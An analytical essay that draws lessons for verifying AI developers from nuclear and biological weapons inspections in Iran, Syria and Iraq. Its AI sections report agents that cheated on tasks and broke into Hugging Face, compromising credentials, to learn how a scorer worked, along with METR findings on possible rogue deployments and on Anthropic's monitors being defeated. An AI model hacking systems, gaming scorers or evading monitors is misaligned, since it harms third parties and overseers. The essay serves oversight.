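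Apollo wants outside evaluators to see a model's raw reasoning and intermediate activations (the numbers it calculates while producing an answer), to have versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to train the model further. If the developer can reduce the model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to as well. Apollo also proposes a general rule that outside evaluators should get the same level of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

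Developers have serious reasons to be careful about access. A helpful-only model with no filters is the version a terrorist would most like to steal, and the ability to train it further would make it even more useful. Detailed records of its internal workings could also help a competitor. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it provides deeper access when an important safety question requires it, but only under strict security. OpenAI therefore still decides which questions are important enough.

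Apollo addresses security only briefly, saying that sensitive tests could take place in protected, isolated environments and that researchers still need to work out the technical details. Until they do, a developer could keep the weights on its own machines and run the extra training on examples that the evaluator chooses. She could then measure the result without holding the model. She would be relying on the developer to carry out the training, but she could check that it had by including an invented fact in her examples and asking the model about it afterwards.

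## Finding evidence the inspected party does not control

An evaluator who reads a model's raw reasoning, or trains the model further, still relies on the developer's machines, files and staff. To check whether the information they provide is accurate, she needs evidence from elsewhere. Weapons inspectors use six main sources, listed here roughly by how independent each is of the inspected party.

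| Source | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Somebody handled a material at a particular place | Traces travel on clothes and second-hand equipment, and somebody could plant them |
| Satellite images | Buildings, vehicles and digging, and when they appeared | Analysts see the roof and guess at what is under it |
| Supplier and trade records | What the party bought, how much and when | Many goods have innocent uses, and sellers hide illegal sales |
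| Other states' intelligence | Plans, names and hidden sites | A rival may select, exaggerate or forge, and won't reveal its source |
| Former staff | How the work was organised and where the records are | They may want money, asylum or revenge, or have known only a small part |
| Interviews the party arranges | Details to check elsewhere | The party picks the witnesses and can coach or punish them |

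The order is rough. Inspectors need a state's permission to collect dust from a workshop, but anyone with a satellite can photograph its roof. Evidence outside the inspected party's control can also be unreliable, since whoever controls it may also want a particular result. A hostile government, a supplier protecting a customer, or a victim playing down its losses can mislead an inspector.

### How environmental sampling works

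Work with uranium or plutonium releases tiny particles that settle on floors, pipes and clothing, and cleaning rarely removes them all. The IAEA looks for them by swipe sampling:

1. An inspector in fresh gloves wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth about 10 cm square and seals it in bags. She takes several swipes, so the agency can keep some for a later check.
2. The agency replaces the site's name with a code and sends the cloths to laboratories in different countries.
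3. The laboratories remove the particles and find the ones that contain uranium.
4. They fire a beam of ions at single particles and sort the atoms that come off by mass, which gives the proportion of each isotope.
5. Inspectors compare the results with the work the state has declared there.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power-station fuel 3–5%, and weapon-grade uranium about 90%. If a plant has declared enrichment only to 4%, a particle at 20% needs an explanation. Even a ball of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across, weighing about 6 trillionths of a gram, contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for the instrument to measure.

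Laboratories examine particles individually because an average can hide a single highly enriched one. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium, which is 0.72% uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 60%. If the laboratory dissolved them all together, it would measure about 0.78%, barely above the natural level.

A particle shows that uranium was present, but not who brought it. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Iran said the uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts bought abroad. Pakistan, where the parts originated, later let inspectors test similar components, and the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Natural uranium also occurs in soil, so inspectors look for signs of chemical processing.

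Weapon design leaves much less for a swipe to pick up. Engineers can simulate how a bomb's core will compress, then test the explosives around a substitute metal such as tungsten, all without nuclear material. Fast detonators also have uses in mining and conventional weapons, so finding one proves little. Inspectors investigating design work therefore depend more on documents and testimony, which are easier to falsify or suppress than dust.

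### Documents supplied by Iran's adversaries

In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA a set of documents that had reportedly come out of Iran on a laptop. They described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile nose cone that seemed designed to hold a nuclear warhead. Iran accepted that some of the people and organisations named in them were real, but said the documents were forgeries.

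The agency had much of this material only in electronic form, and the states that supplied it wouldn't let the agency give Iran copies. Iran complained that it couldn't answer accusations it wasn't allowed to study. The suppliers feared that an exact copy would reveal who had taken the material. Both concerns were reasonable, but the secrecy made it harder to test the documents the way inspectors had tested the Niger letters.

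Iran could also point to an American operation that made planted evidence plausible. In 2000 the CIA used a Russian scientist to deliver deliberately flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's mission in Vienna. An inspector who found those plans in Tehran years later might have mistaken them for Iran's own work.

In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence in an annex to a regular report. The annex set out 12 areas of concern about possible military work and judged the information "overall, credible" (Amano 2015, *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). More than ten states had contributed information, and the agency added its own findings, including satellite images, purchasing records and interviews with people who had been involved. The agency said the technical details, names and dates were consistent with one another.

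Intelligence services share reports, so if all ten governments had read the same laptop files, their agreement would add no evidence. The purchasing records and interviews the IAEA gathered were better support because they could have contradicted the files. The IAEA also asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist it believed had run the programme. Iran never allowed it, and he was assassinated in 2020.

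### Parchin and the 2015 assessment

The annex also described a large steel chamber for explosives tests, which Iran had reportedly installed in 2000 at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing unusual, but they had not visited the building that reportedly housed the chamber. They learned of that building only in 2011, and Iran refused their request to see it. The inspectors' legal position was weak because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, as IAEA (2025) records.

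From February 2012, satellite images showed Iranian workers demolishing structures around the building, removing soil and later laying asphalt. The IAEA said this would seriously undermine its ability to verify what had happened there. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, doubted this and thought the agency's case about the chamber was weak. The images didn't establish why the work was done, though a government that wanted to clear its name could have let inspectors in first.

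Inspectors got their samples in September 2015, under an agreement to settle the outstanding questions by the end of the year. Iranian technicians took the samples by wiping surfaces while the agency monitored the process. Amano, then head of the IAEA, visited the building and found it empty. The agency defended the procedure, but it let the inspected party help collect evidence that is valuable mainly because that party doesn't control it. The laboratories found two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency also said its evidence didn't support Iran's claim that the building had been a chemical store.

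The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (December 2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and had continued some of it afterwards. According to the passages reproduced in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work hadn't gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and the agency had no credible indications of any such work after 2009. The IAEA also reported no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with this work. The agency's board then closed the matter.

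### The stolen archive and the uranium particles

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of papers and discs. In April, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented them as Iran's nuclear weapons archive, containing about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files. Iran called it a fabrication. Israel gave the IAEA copies and showed selected documents to outside researchers, including a Harvard team that thought they were authentic.

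Israel wanted to end the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and it chose which parts of the archive outsiders saw first. Such a selection can mislead even when every page is genuine, for instance by leaving out a memo that cancelled a project. But the archive also named places that inspectors could check without trusting Israel.

The IAEA began asking about four sites that Iran had never declared. In February 2019, inspectors took swipe samples at Turquzabad, a container yard that Netanyahu had called a secret atomic warehouse, and found processed uranium. Iran delayed access to two more sites, Varamin and Marivan, until the summer of 2020, and swipes from both also contained uranium. The fourth, Lavisan-Shian, had little left to sample because Iran had razed it in 2003 and 2004. Inspectors learned where to look from Israel's documents, but the uranium was evidence independent of them.

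In May 2025, the IAEA judged in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post (2025) reports that Iran then stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, notes that the IAEA had never before directly connected the four sites and the missing nuclear material.

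At Lavisan-Shian, Iran used a disc of uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources driven by explosives, according to MyInd's *Iran conducted undeclared nuclear activities at three secret sites*. A neutron source can start the chain reaction in a bomb. This kind of design work usually leaves few traces. Because the experiment used uranium, Iran's duty to declare nuclear material applied, whatever the experiment's purpose.

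Iran objected that the IAEA was reopening an inquiry into weapons research that it had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* finds this unconvincing, because closing that inquiry didn't excuse Iran from accounting for its uranium, even uranium it had used 20 years earlier.

In its official reply, which the IAEA circulated, Iran said its security services had found further clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. Inspectors can't rule this out, because a hostile intelligence service could carry a few grams of uranium dust into a yard. But for sabotage to explain all the evidence, the saboteurs would have needed to match the particles at several sites to the documents and to old satellite images. Iran's conduct also weakened its claim. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*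 quotes the agency's complaint that Iran had repeatedly "sanitized locations" and given inaccurate explanations.

### The loss of access since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in, bombing several nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since.

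Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken series of observations connecting what they last verified with what exists now. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), written before the attack, reports that the agency had already lost this continuity for Iran's centrifuge production after Iran removed the monitoring equipment. If inspectors don't know how many centrifuges Iran has made, they can't be sure that all of them are in the plants they know about.

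The attack extended the problem to the uranium itself. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this is an old estimate, not a current inventory. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

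Little had changed by November 2026. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but no other facility. The same month, the board referred Iran to the Security Council. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It proposed gradual, technical steps towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

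At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the interruption of inspections reversed cause and effect, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Days earlier, a deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors wouldn't reach the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable, since its facilities were bombed again in the war that began in February 2026. But having a good reason to keep inspectors out doesn't make the uranium any easier to account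 for.

Satellites can only partly replace the inspectors. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Grossi said in October there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. Analysts can see construction in satellite images, but Iran's whole stock of uranium enriched to 60% would fit into a few dozen small cylinders, which one truck could move on a cloudy night.

### The destroyed building at Dair Alzour

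In Syria, inspectors had to identify a building that no longer existed. Israel had bombed the building, at Dair Alzour, in September 2007. The United States waited until April 2008 to tell the IAEA that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, and to release photographs said to have been taken inside it. By then Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site.

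Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008. Swipes and soil samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said had come from Israel's missiles. The agency thought this unlikely. It compared images of the building with known reactors, studied the pumps and pipes that ran to the Euphrates, and looked at what Syria had bought abroad. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The evidence about the building's purpose was weaker, and American officials had only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant to extract plutonium.

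More evidence came from other sites in 2024, when Syria let inspectors take samples at three places thought to be connected to Dair Alzour. Swipes from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The government that replaced Assad's let inspectors return to that site in 2025, but told them it had no information to explain the particles. The particles, found 17 years after the bombing, support the reactor finding, though they can't show what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

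### Records kept by suppliers

UN inspectors used suppliers' sales records, more than any other evidence, to expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. In early 1995, UNSCOM, the inspection commission, learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The invoices couldn't show what Iraq had grown, but they made its explanation impossible to believe. Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of the medium, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for weapons.

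For AI, the corresponding suppliers are chip makers and cloud companies. Chip sales put a rough upper limit on a developer's computing power. Satellite images offer a second estimate, because they show a data centre's cooling equipment, which indicates roughly how much electricity the site can use. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site has room for about 71,000 chips. A developer that declared 30,000 would need to explain the difference, though the reason may simply be that half the building is empty or rented by another company.

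A verifier should get these records straight from the supplier. Financial auditors check bank balances this way. With the client's authorisation, the bank replies directly to the auditor's letter, so the client never handles the correspondence. An AI developer could sign a similar authorisation that lets its cloud company answer an evaluator directly. However, cloud companies have a motive to protect large customers, whose business they want to keep. And if a developer owns its data centres, there may be no outside supplier to ask about daily use.

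### Hugging Face's own timeline

The best outside evidence about an AI system's behaviour in 2026 came from Hugging Face, the company it broke into. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports the break-in and analyses more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was responsible. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models had done it.

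Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from its own platform's logs and from logs it recovered from a third party's machine, which the attackers had taken over and used as a base. It found that the attackers had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and some technical records of search queries. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

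Hugging Face's platform logs deserve more trust than the logs from the captured machine, where the attackers had administrator rights and could have changed what was recorded. But the attackers had also got into parts of the platform. Hugging Face had an interest in reporting a small breach, which would worry customers less, but it had no reason to protect OpenAI.

Hugging Face's evidence showed what happened much better than it showed why. In its timeline, Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's transcripts, found that there were about 700 agents and that their main motive was different. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a solution. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer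 obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

An outsider would have needed OpenAI's transcripts to get the motive right and Hugging Face's platform logs to check the actions independently. The obvious next step is to trace a random sample of actions from the logs to the transcripts. Other companies could also contribute evidence, since OpenAI said its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

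### Models the public can't use

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can buy access and repeat the developer's published tests from an ordinary account. Security researchers often find ways past the safeguards within days. One successful attack is good evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed attack may only mean that a filter blocked an answer the model could have given. The developer can also recognise and ban accounts that keep asking about nerve agents. If the developer releases the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, outsiders can test the model without the company's knowledge, but the release can't be undone if they find a dangerous capability.

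Most of these sources don't exist for an unreleased model, which has no customers to notice odd behaviour, no public endpoint to test and usually no affected third party. Computing bills show at most that something was running. Yet according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, companies often use their most capable models internally for months before release, with broad permissions, and no US federal rule requires an independent assessment of that use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released, and outsiders got independent evidence about that model only because it was used to break into another organisation's computers.

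In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tried to assess such models with the developers' help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence behind each part of the assessment.

| Question | From the developers | From METR's own work | From public sources |
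|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | How staff use them internally | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks | Reports of real-world performance |
| Would they attempt harm? | Privately reported incidents, the companies' own tests, and the incentives in training | Cheating in METR's tasks | Incidents described in the companies' publications |
| Could they succeed? | Model designs, monitoring arrangements, and statements about training | Tests without written reasoning, and attacks on Anthropic's monitors | None listed |

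METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they couldn't hide a large one from a company actively investigating, or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR also expected them to get better at both in the coming months.

The developers' contribution matters most in the last row. METR relied on the companies' information about model design to conclude that their best models had to write out long chains of reasoning, which a monitor could read. It also relied on their statements that they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR had better evidence about Anthropic's monitors, because a METR staff member spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat them. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort,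 but monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming, as they would an AI agent's. Nobody had done the same at the other three companies. METR didn't publish the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI until October.

The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That number is hard to interpret because a company that searches its logs carefully and reports what it finds will contribute more incidents than one that doesn't look. METR also gave weight to "noteworthy absence of evidence". For example, it found no real case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. Giving weight to such an absence is reasonable where METR could have expected to see a case, but METR couldn't see incidents that a company had missed or kept to itself.

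### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Under the proposal, independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely.

The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They could not determine this from any log, so they would put the same models in similar situations and observe what the models do.

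Then they would look for the cause. They might search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour, or retrain a model without part of that data and check whether the behaviour disappears. They would also interview staff and judge whether the company's planned remedy addresses the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that narrower early inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

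This is a good list of questions, but the developer controls nearly all the evidence needed to answer them. The proposal would work better if it gave equal prominence to records from victims and suppliers, and if investigators collected those records before the developer had decided on its version of events. Staff interviews are the only part of METR's list that could lead investigators to evidence they didn't know existed, so it matters whether staff feel free to talk.

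### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors in.

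Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him what he had done wrong or when, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their posts. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

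OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it would forgive good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and gave no details of the breach.

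Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and OpenAI may know things it can't fairly publish about former employees. But it is also asking people to accept a serious accusation without evidence. TheZvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, which reflects the company's reputation but doesn't show what happened.

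The dispute damages verification regardless of who is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who knows about a missing test run now has to consider that two people who worked closely with evaluators lost their jobs, and that neither says he got a clear explanation of which rule he had broken. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing exactly what staff may tell an assessor and letting someone outside the company hear disputes. Without such protection, the pre-approved interviews in the autumn assessments will be less useful.

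Former employees are freer to talk, but their evidence needs the same checks as anyone else's. They may be angry, hold shares in a competitor, misremember, or invent what their listeners want to hear, as some Iraqi defectors did. Evaluators learn most from them by asking for verifiable details, such as the name of a test, the week it ran and the folder where the results were saved.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

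California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

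The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The evaluators METR and Apollo are none of these. An engineer who reports a suppressed result to the attorney general therefore has much better protection than one who reports it to an on-site evaluator, even though the evaluator is more likely to understand it. An engineer outside the safety teams may not be covered at all.

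The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect employees, contractors and former staff, and they protect people who go to the press in limited circumstances. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect a wider group of workers who report AI dangers or security failures to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and would stop companies from using contracts to make workers waive those rights.

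None of these laws was written with embedded assessors in mind. A developer could close much of the gap itself by promising in the assessment contract not to punish staff for answering an assessor's questions truthfully, and by letting staff enforce that promise in court.

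## Reaching a conclusion when evidence is missing or refused

An evaluator who has tried every source may still have gaps in her evidence, because nobody kept the records or because the inspected party won't hand them over. She then has to decide what to infer from those gaps. In the most damaging known mistake of this kind, several governments took Iraq's missing records as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 they went to war largely over weapons that Iraq had destroyed twelve years earlier.

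### The secret destruction of 1991

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear programmes. In August the council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure". Over the next six years Iraq submitted several declarations with that title, often replacing one after inspectors caught an omission.

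UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives Iraq's later account of the summer of 1991. In early July, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, ordered his staff to destroy weapons without telling the inspectors. They destroyed bombs, warheads, missiles, stocks of chemical and biological agent and, according to Iraq, most of the paperwork. Iraq said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", the first inspection commission. The secrecy delayed the inspections by years because inspectors could never establish how much Iraq had destroyed, or when.

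Iraq also hid the whole biological programme and disguised its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory. Suppliers' records helped to expose the programme, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and gave inspectors boxes of research papers, plans, photographs and videotapes from his chicken farm. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. Kamel told UN interviewers that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons, but their notes became public only in early 2003.

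The chicken-farm papers supported parts of Iraq's account and contradicted others. For example, videotapes matched its description of weapons tests with botulinum toxin, but a document showed that Iraq had started research on fungal toxins earlier, and with more staff, than it had declared.

The physical evidence was just as mixed. Inspectors recovered three intact biological bomb casings and fragments of 20 others where Iraq said it had destroyed them. But Iraq also said that 15 missile warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that its staff had destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM checked an aerial photograph from 9 July and saw no warheads and no destruction.

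In September 1997 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed to treat Iraq's latest weapons declarations as final. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public investigation into the war, UNSCOM still found the biological declaration "incomplete", with "significant inaccuracies". Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and didn't return for almost four years.

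### The missing anthrax

By March 2003 UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, had sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups. Its reasoning about anthrax went roughly like this:

1. Iraq said it had made about 8,445 litres and stopped at the end of 1990. But it was planning to convert 12 aircraft fuel tanks, each holding over 2,000 litres, into anthrax sprayers, so it had every reason to continue.
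2. UNMOVIC had other information that pointed to another 7,000 litres. Two plants could have made that much in the first two weeks of 1991, and the growth medium that Iraq declared lost or stolen would have been enough.
3. Iraq had ordered all dangerous materials out of its weapons plants before the war, so the bulk anthrax had probably left Al Hakam.
4. Iraq said it had destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. By then it was expecting inspectors there at any time, so its staff would hardly have brought the anthrax back.
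5. The destruction that Iraq described had therefore probably not happened, and there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived and might still exist.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned the people who had run the programme. Its *Bulk BW Agents* largely supports the first four steps. Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of agent that it never declared, and one former staff member said production had continued until the day before the war.

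According to The Washington Times (2005), Rihab Taha, the scientist who ran Al Hakam, told her interrogators that her staff had moved anthrax out of the plant in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces. Later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it on the ground nearby, beside a Special Republican Guard barracks. She said they kept quiet mainly because they feared what the regime would do if it learned where they had put it.

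The inspectors were right that Iraq was lying about the anthrax, but at the fifth step they mistakenly treated evidence against one account of its destruction as evidence that it had not been destroyed. UNMOVIC had told Iraq that it could settle the matter by proving what had happened to the anthrax, but the people who could have proved this were too frightened to tell even their own government.

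The Survey Group saw only a "very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, but it couldn't prove that Iraq had destroyed all of it.

### What the inspectors reported and what governments concluded

Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, was more careful in public than his staff were in their working paper. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) said that one Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He told the council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he didn't rule out the possibility.

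Nine days earlier, US Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented the American case to the same council. Fox News (2015) quotes him as saying of the anthrax discrepancy, "This is evidence, not conjecture. This is true."

| Subject | Inspectors, early 2003 | Powell, February 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | About 10,000 litres may still exist | The discrepancy is evidence | Very small chance that Iraq kept any |
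| Chemical weapons | About 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; a few old munitions remained |
| Scud-type missiles | Unable to verify Iraq's claim that it destroyed them all | Up to a few dozen kept | No evidence that Iraq kept any |

Blix and Powell sometimes interpreted the same evidence differently. Powell showed two satellite images of a munitions depot, with trucks that analysts had identified as decontamination vehicles, and presented them as a sign that Iraq was clearing out the site before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

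Governments also had intelligence that the inspectors couldn't check. Several told UNMOVIC about biological factories mounted on trucks, and UNMOVIC found their reports "reasonably consistent". The consistency meant little, because the story came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. Blix told the council that inspectors must base their reports on evidence they can examine themselves and present publicly.

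When the UN withdrew the inspectors in March, Blix said they had never asserted that Iraq still had such weapons, according to UN News' *Probe for Iraqi weapons should have continued*. This is true of his public briefings, although the "strong presumption" about anthrax came close to asserting it.

The Iraq Survey Group's main findings deserve considerable trust because they embarrassed the government that paid for them. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq's WMD capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended, and that he needed to look strong to deter his enemies. So even a disarmed Iraq had reasons to be evasive. The group relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that he couldn't exclude a slim possibility of leftover stocks (reported by RFE/RL).

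### How much missing records should count

How much a missing record counts as evidence depends on how often an innocent party would also lack it, and nobody has measured that rate.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states that once had banned weapons, half kept them and half destroyed them carelessly. Of the 50 that kept them, 45 (90%) can't produce proper records of destruction. Of the 50 that destroyed them, 30 (60%) can't either. If a verifier knows only that a state can't produce proper records, she should raise her estimate of the probability that it still has weapons from 50% to 60%, because 45 of the 75 states without proper records kept theirs.

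Now suppose that only 10% of the states that destroyed their weapons lack records. Then only five innocent states lack records, alongside the 45 guilty ones, and the estimated probability of guilt rises to 90%.

Iraq was much closer to the first case, but governments that felt sure about Iraq reasoned as if the second applied. They had some reason to, because the chicken-farm boxes proved that Iraqi officials kept detailed records and were willing to hide them. But those boxes mostly described research and development, which scientists have good reason to document, while the destruction was a hurried, secret operation by people who were also getting rid of paperwork. South Africa was closer to the second case, since its old plant records survived and its engineers were available to explain them.

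Treating gaps that share a cause as separate evidence makes the error worse. In the first case, missing records multiply the odds that weapons remain by 1.5. A verifier who found ten such gaps and treated them as independent would raise the probability that weapons remain from 50% to 98%. But Kamel's order could have caused all ten, so the tenth gap might add almost nothing to the first.

The inspections of 2002 and 2003 provided more recent evidence. By mid-February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections without notice at over 300 sites and had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. If such a search would miss hidden weapons half the time, the verifier's 60% probability that they existed should have fallen to about 43%.

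More evidence was also coming. Iraq had named 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons, and it was digging up a disposal site. Less than two weeks before the invasion began, Blix thought the remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months" with active Iraqi cooperation, as Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain* reports.

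If an AI developer has promised to log every test run before it starts, an unexplained gap in the records is much stronger evidence of dishonesty, because an honest developer will rarely have one. Without such a promise, a transcript may be missing only because an engineer deleted it to free disk space.

### What a failed test says about a model

The same method works for a negative AI evaluation. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous. Her test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. Out of 100 such models, 30 have the ability, and the test misses 12 of them. The other 70 also test negative, making 82 negative results in total. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the ability is therefore 12 in 82, or about 15%.

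If a test detects the ability 90% of the time, it misses only three capable models, and the chance that a model has the ability despite a negative result falls to 3 in 73, or about 4%. Getting that chance below 1% would require a test that detects the ability about 98% of the time.

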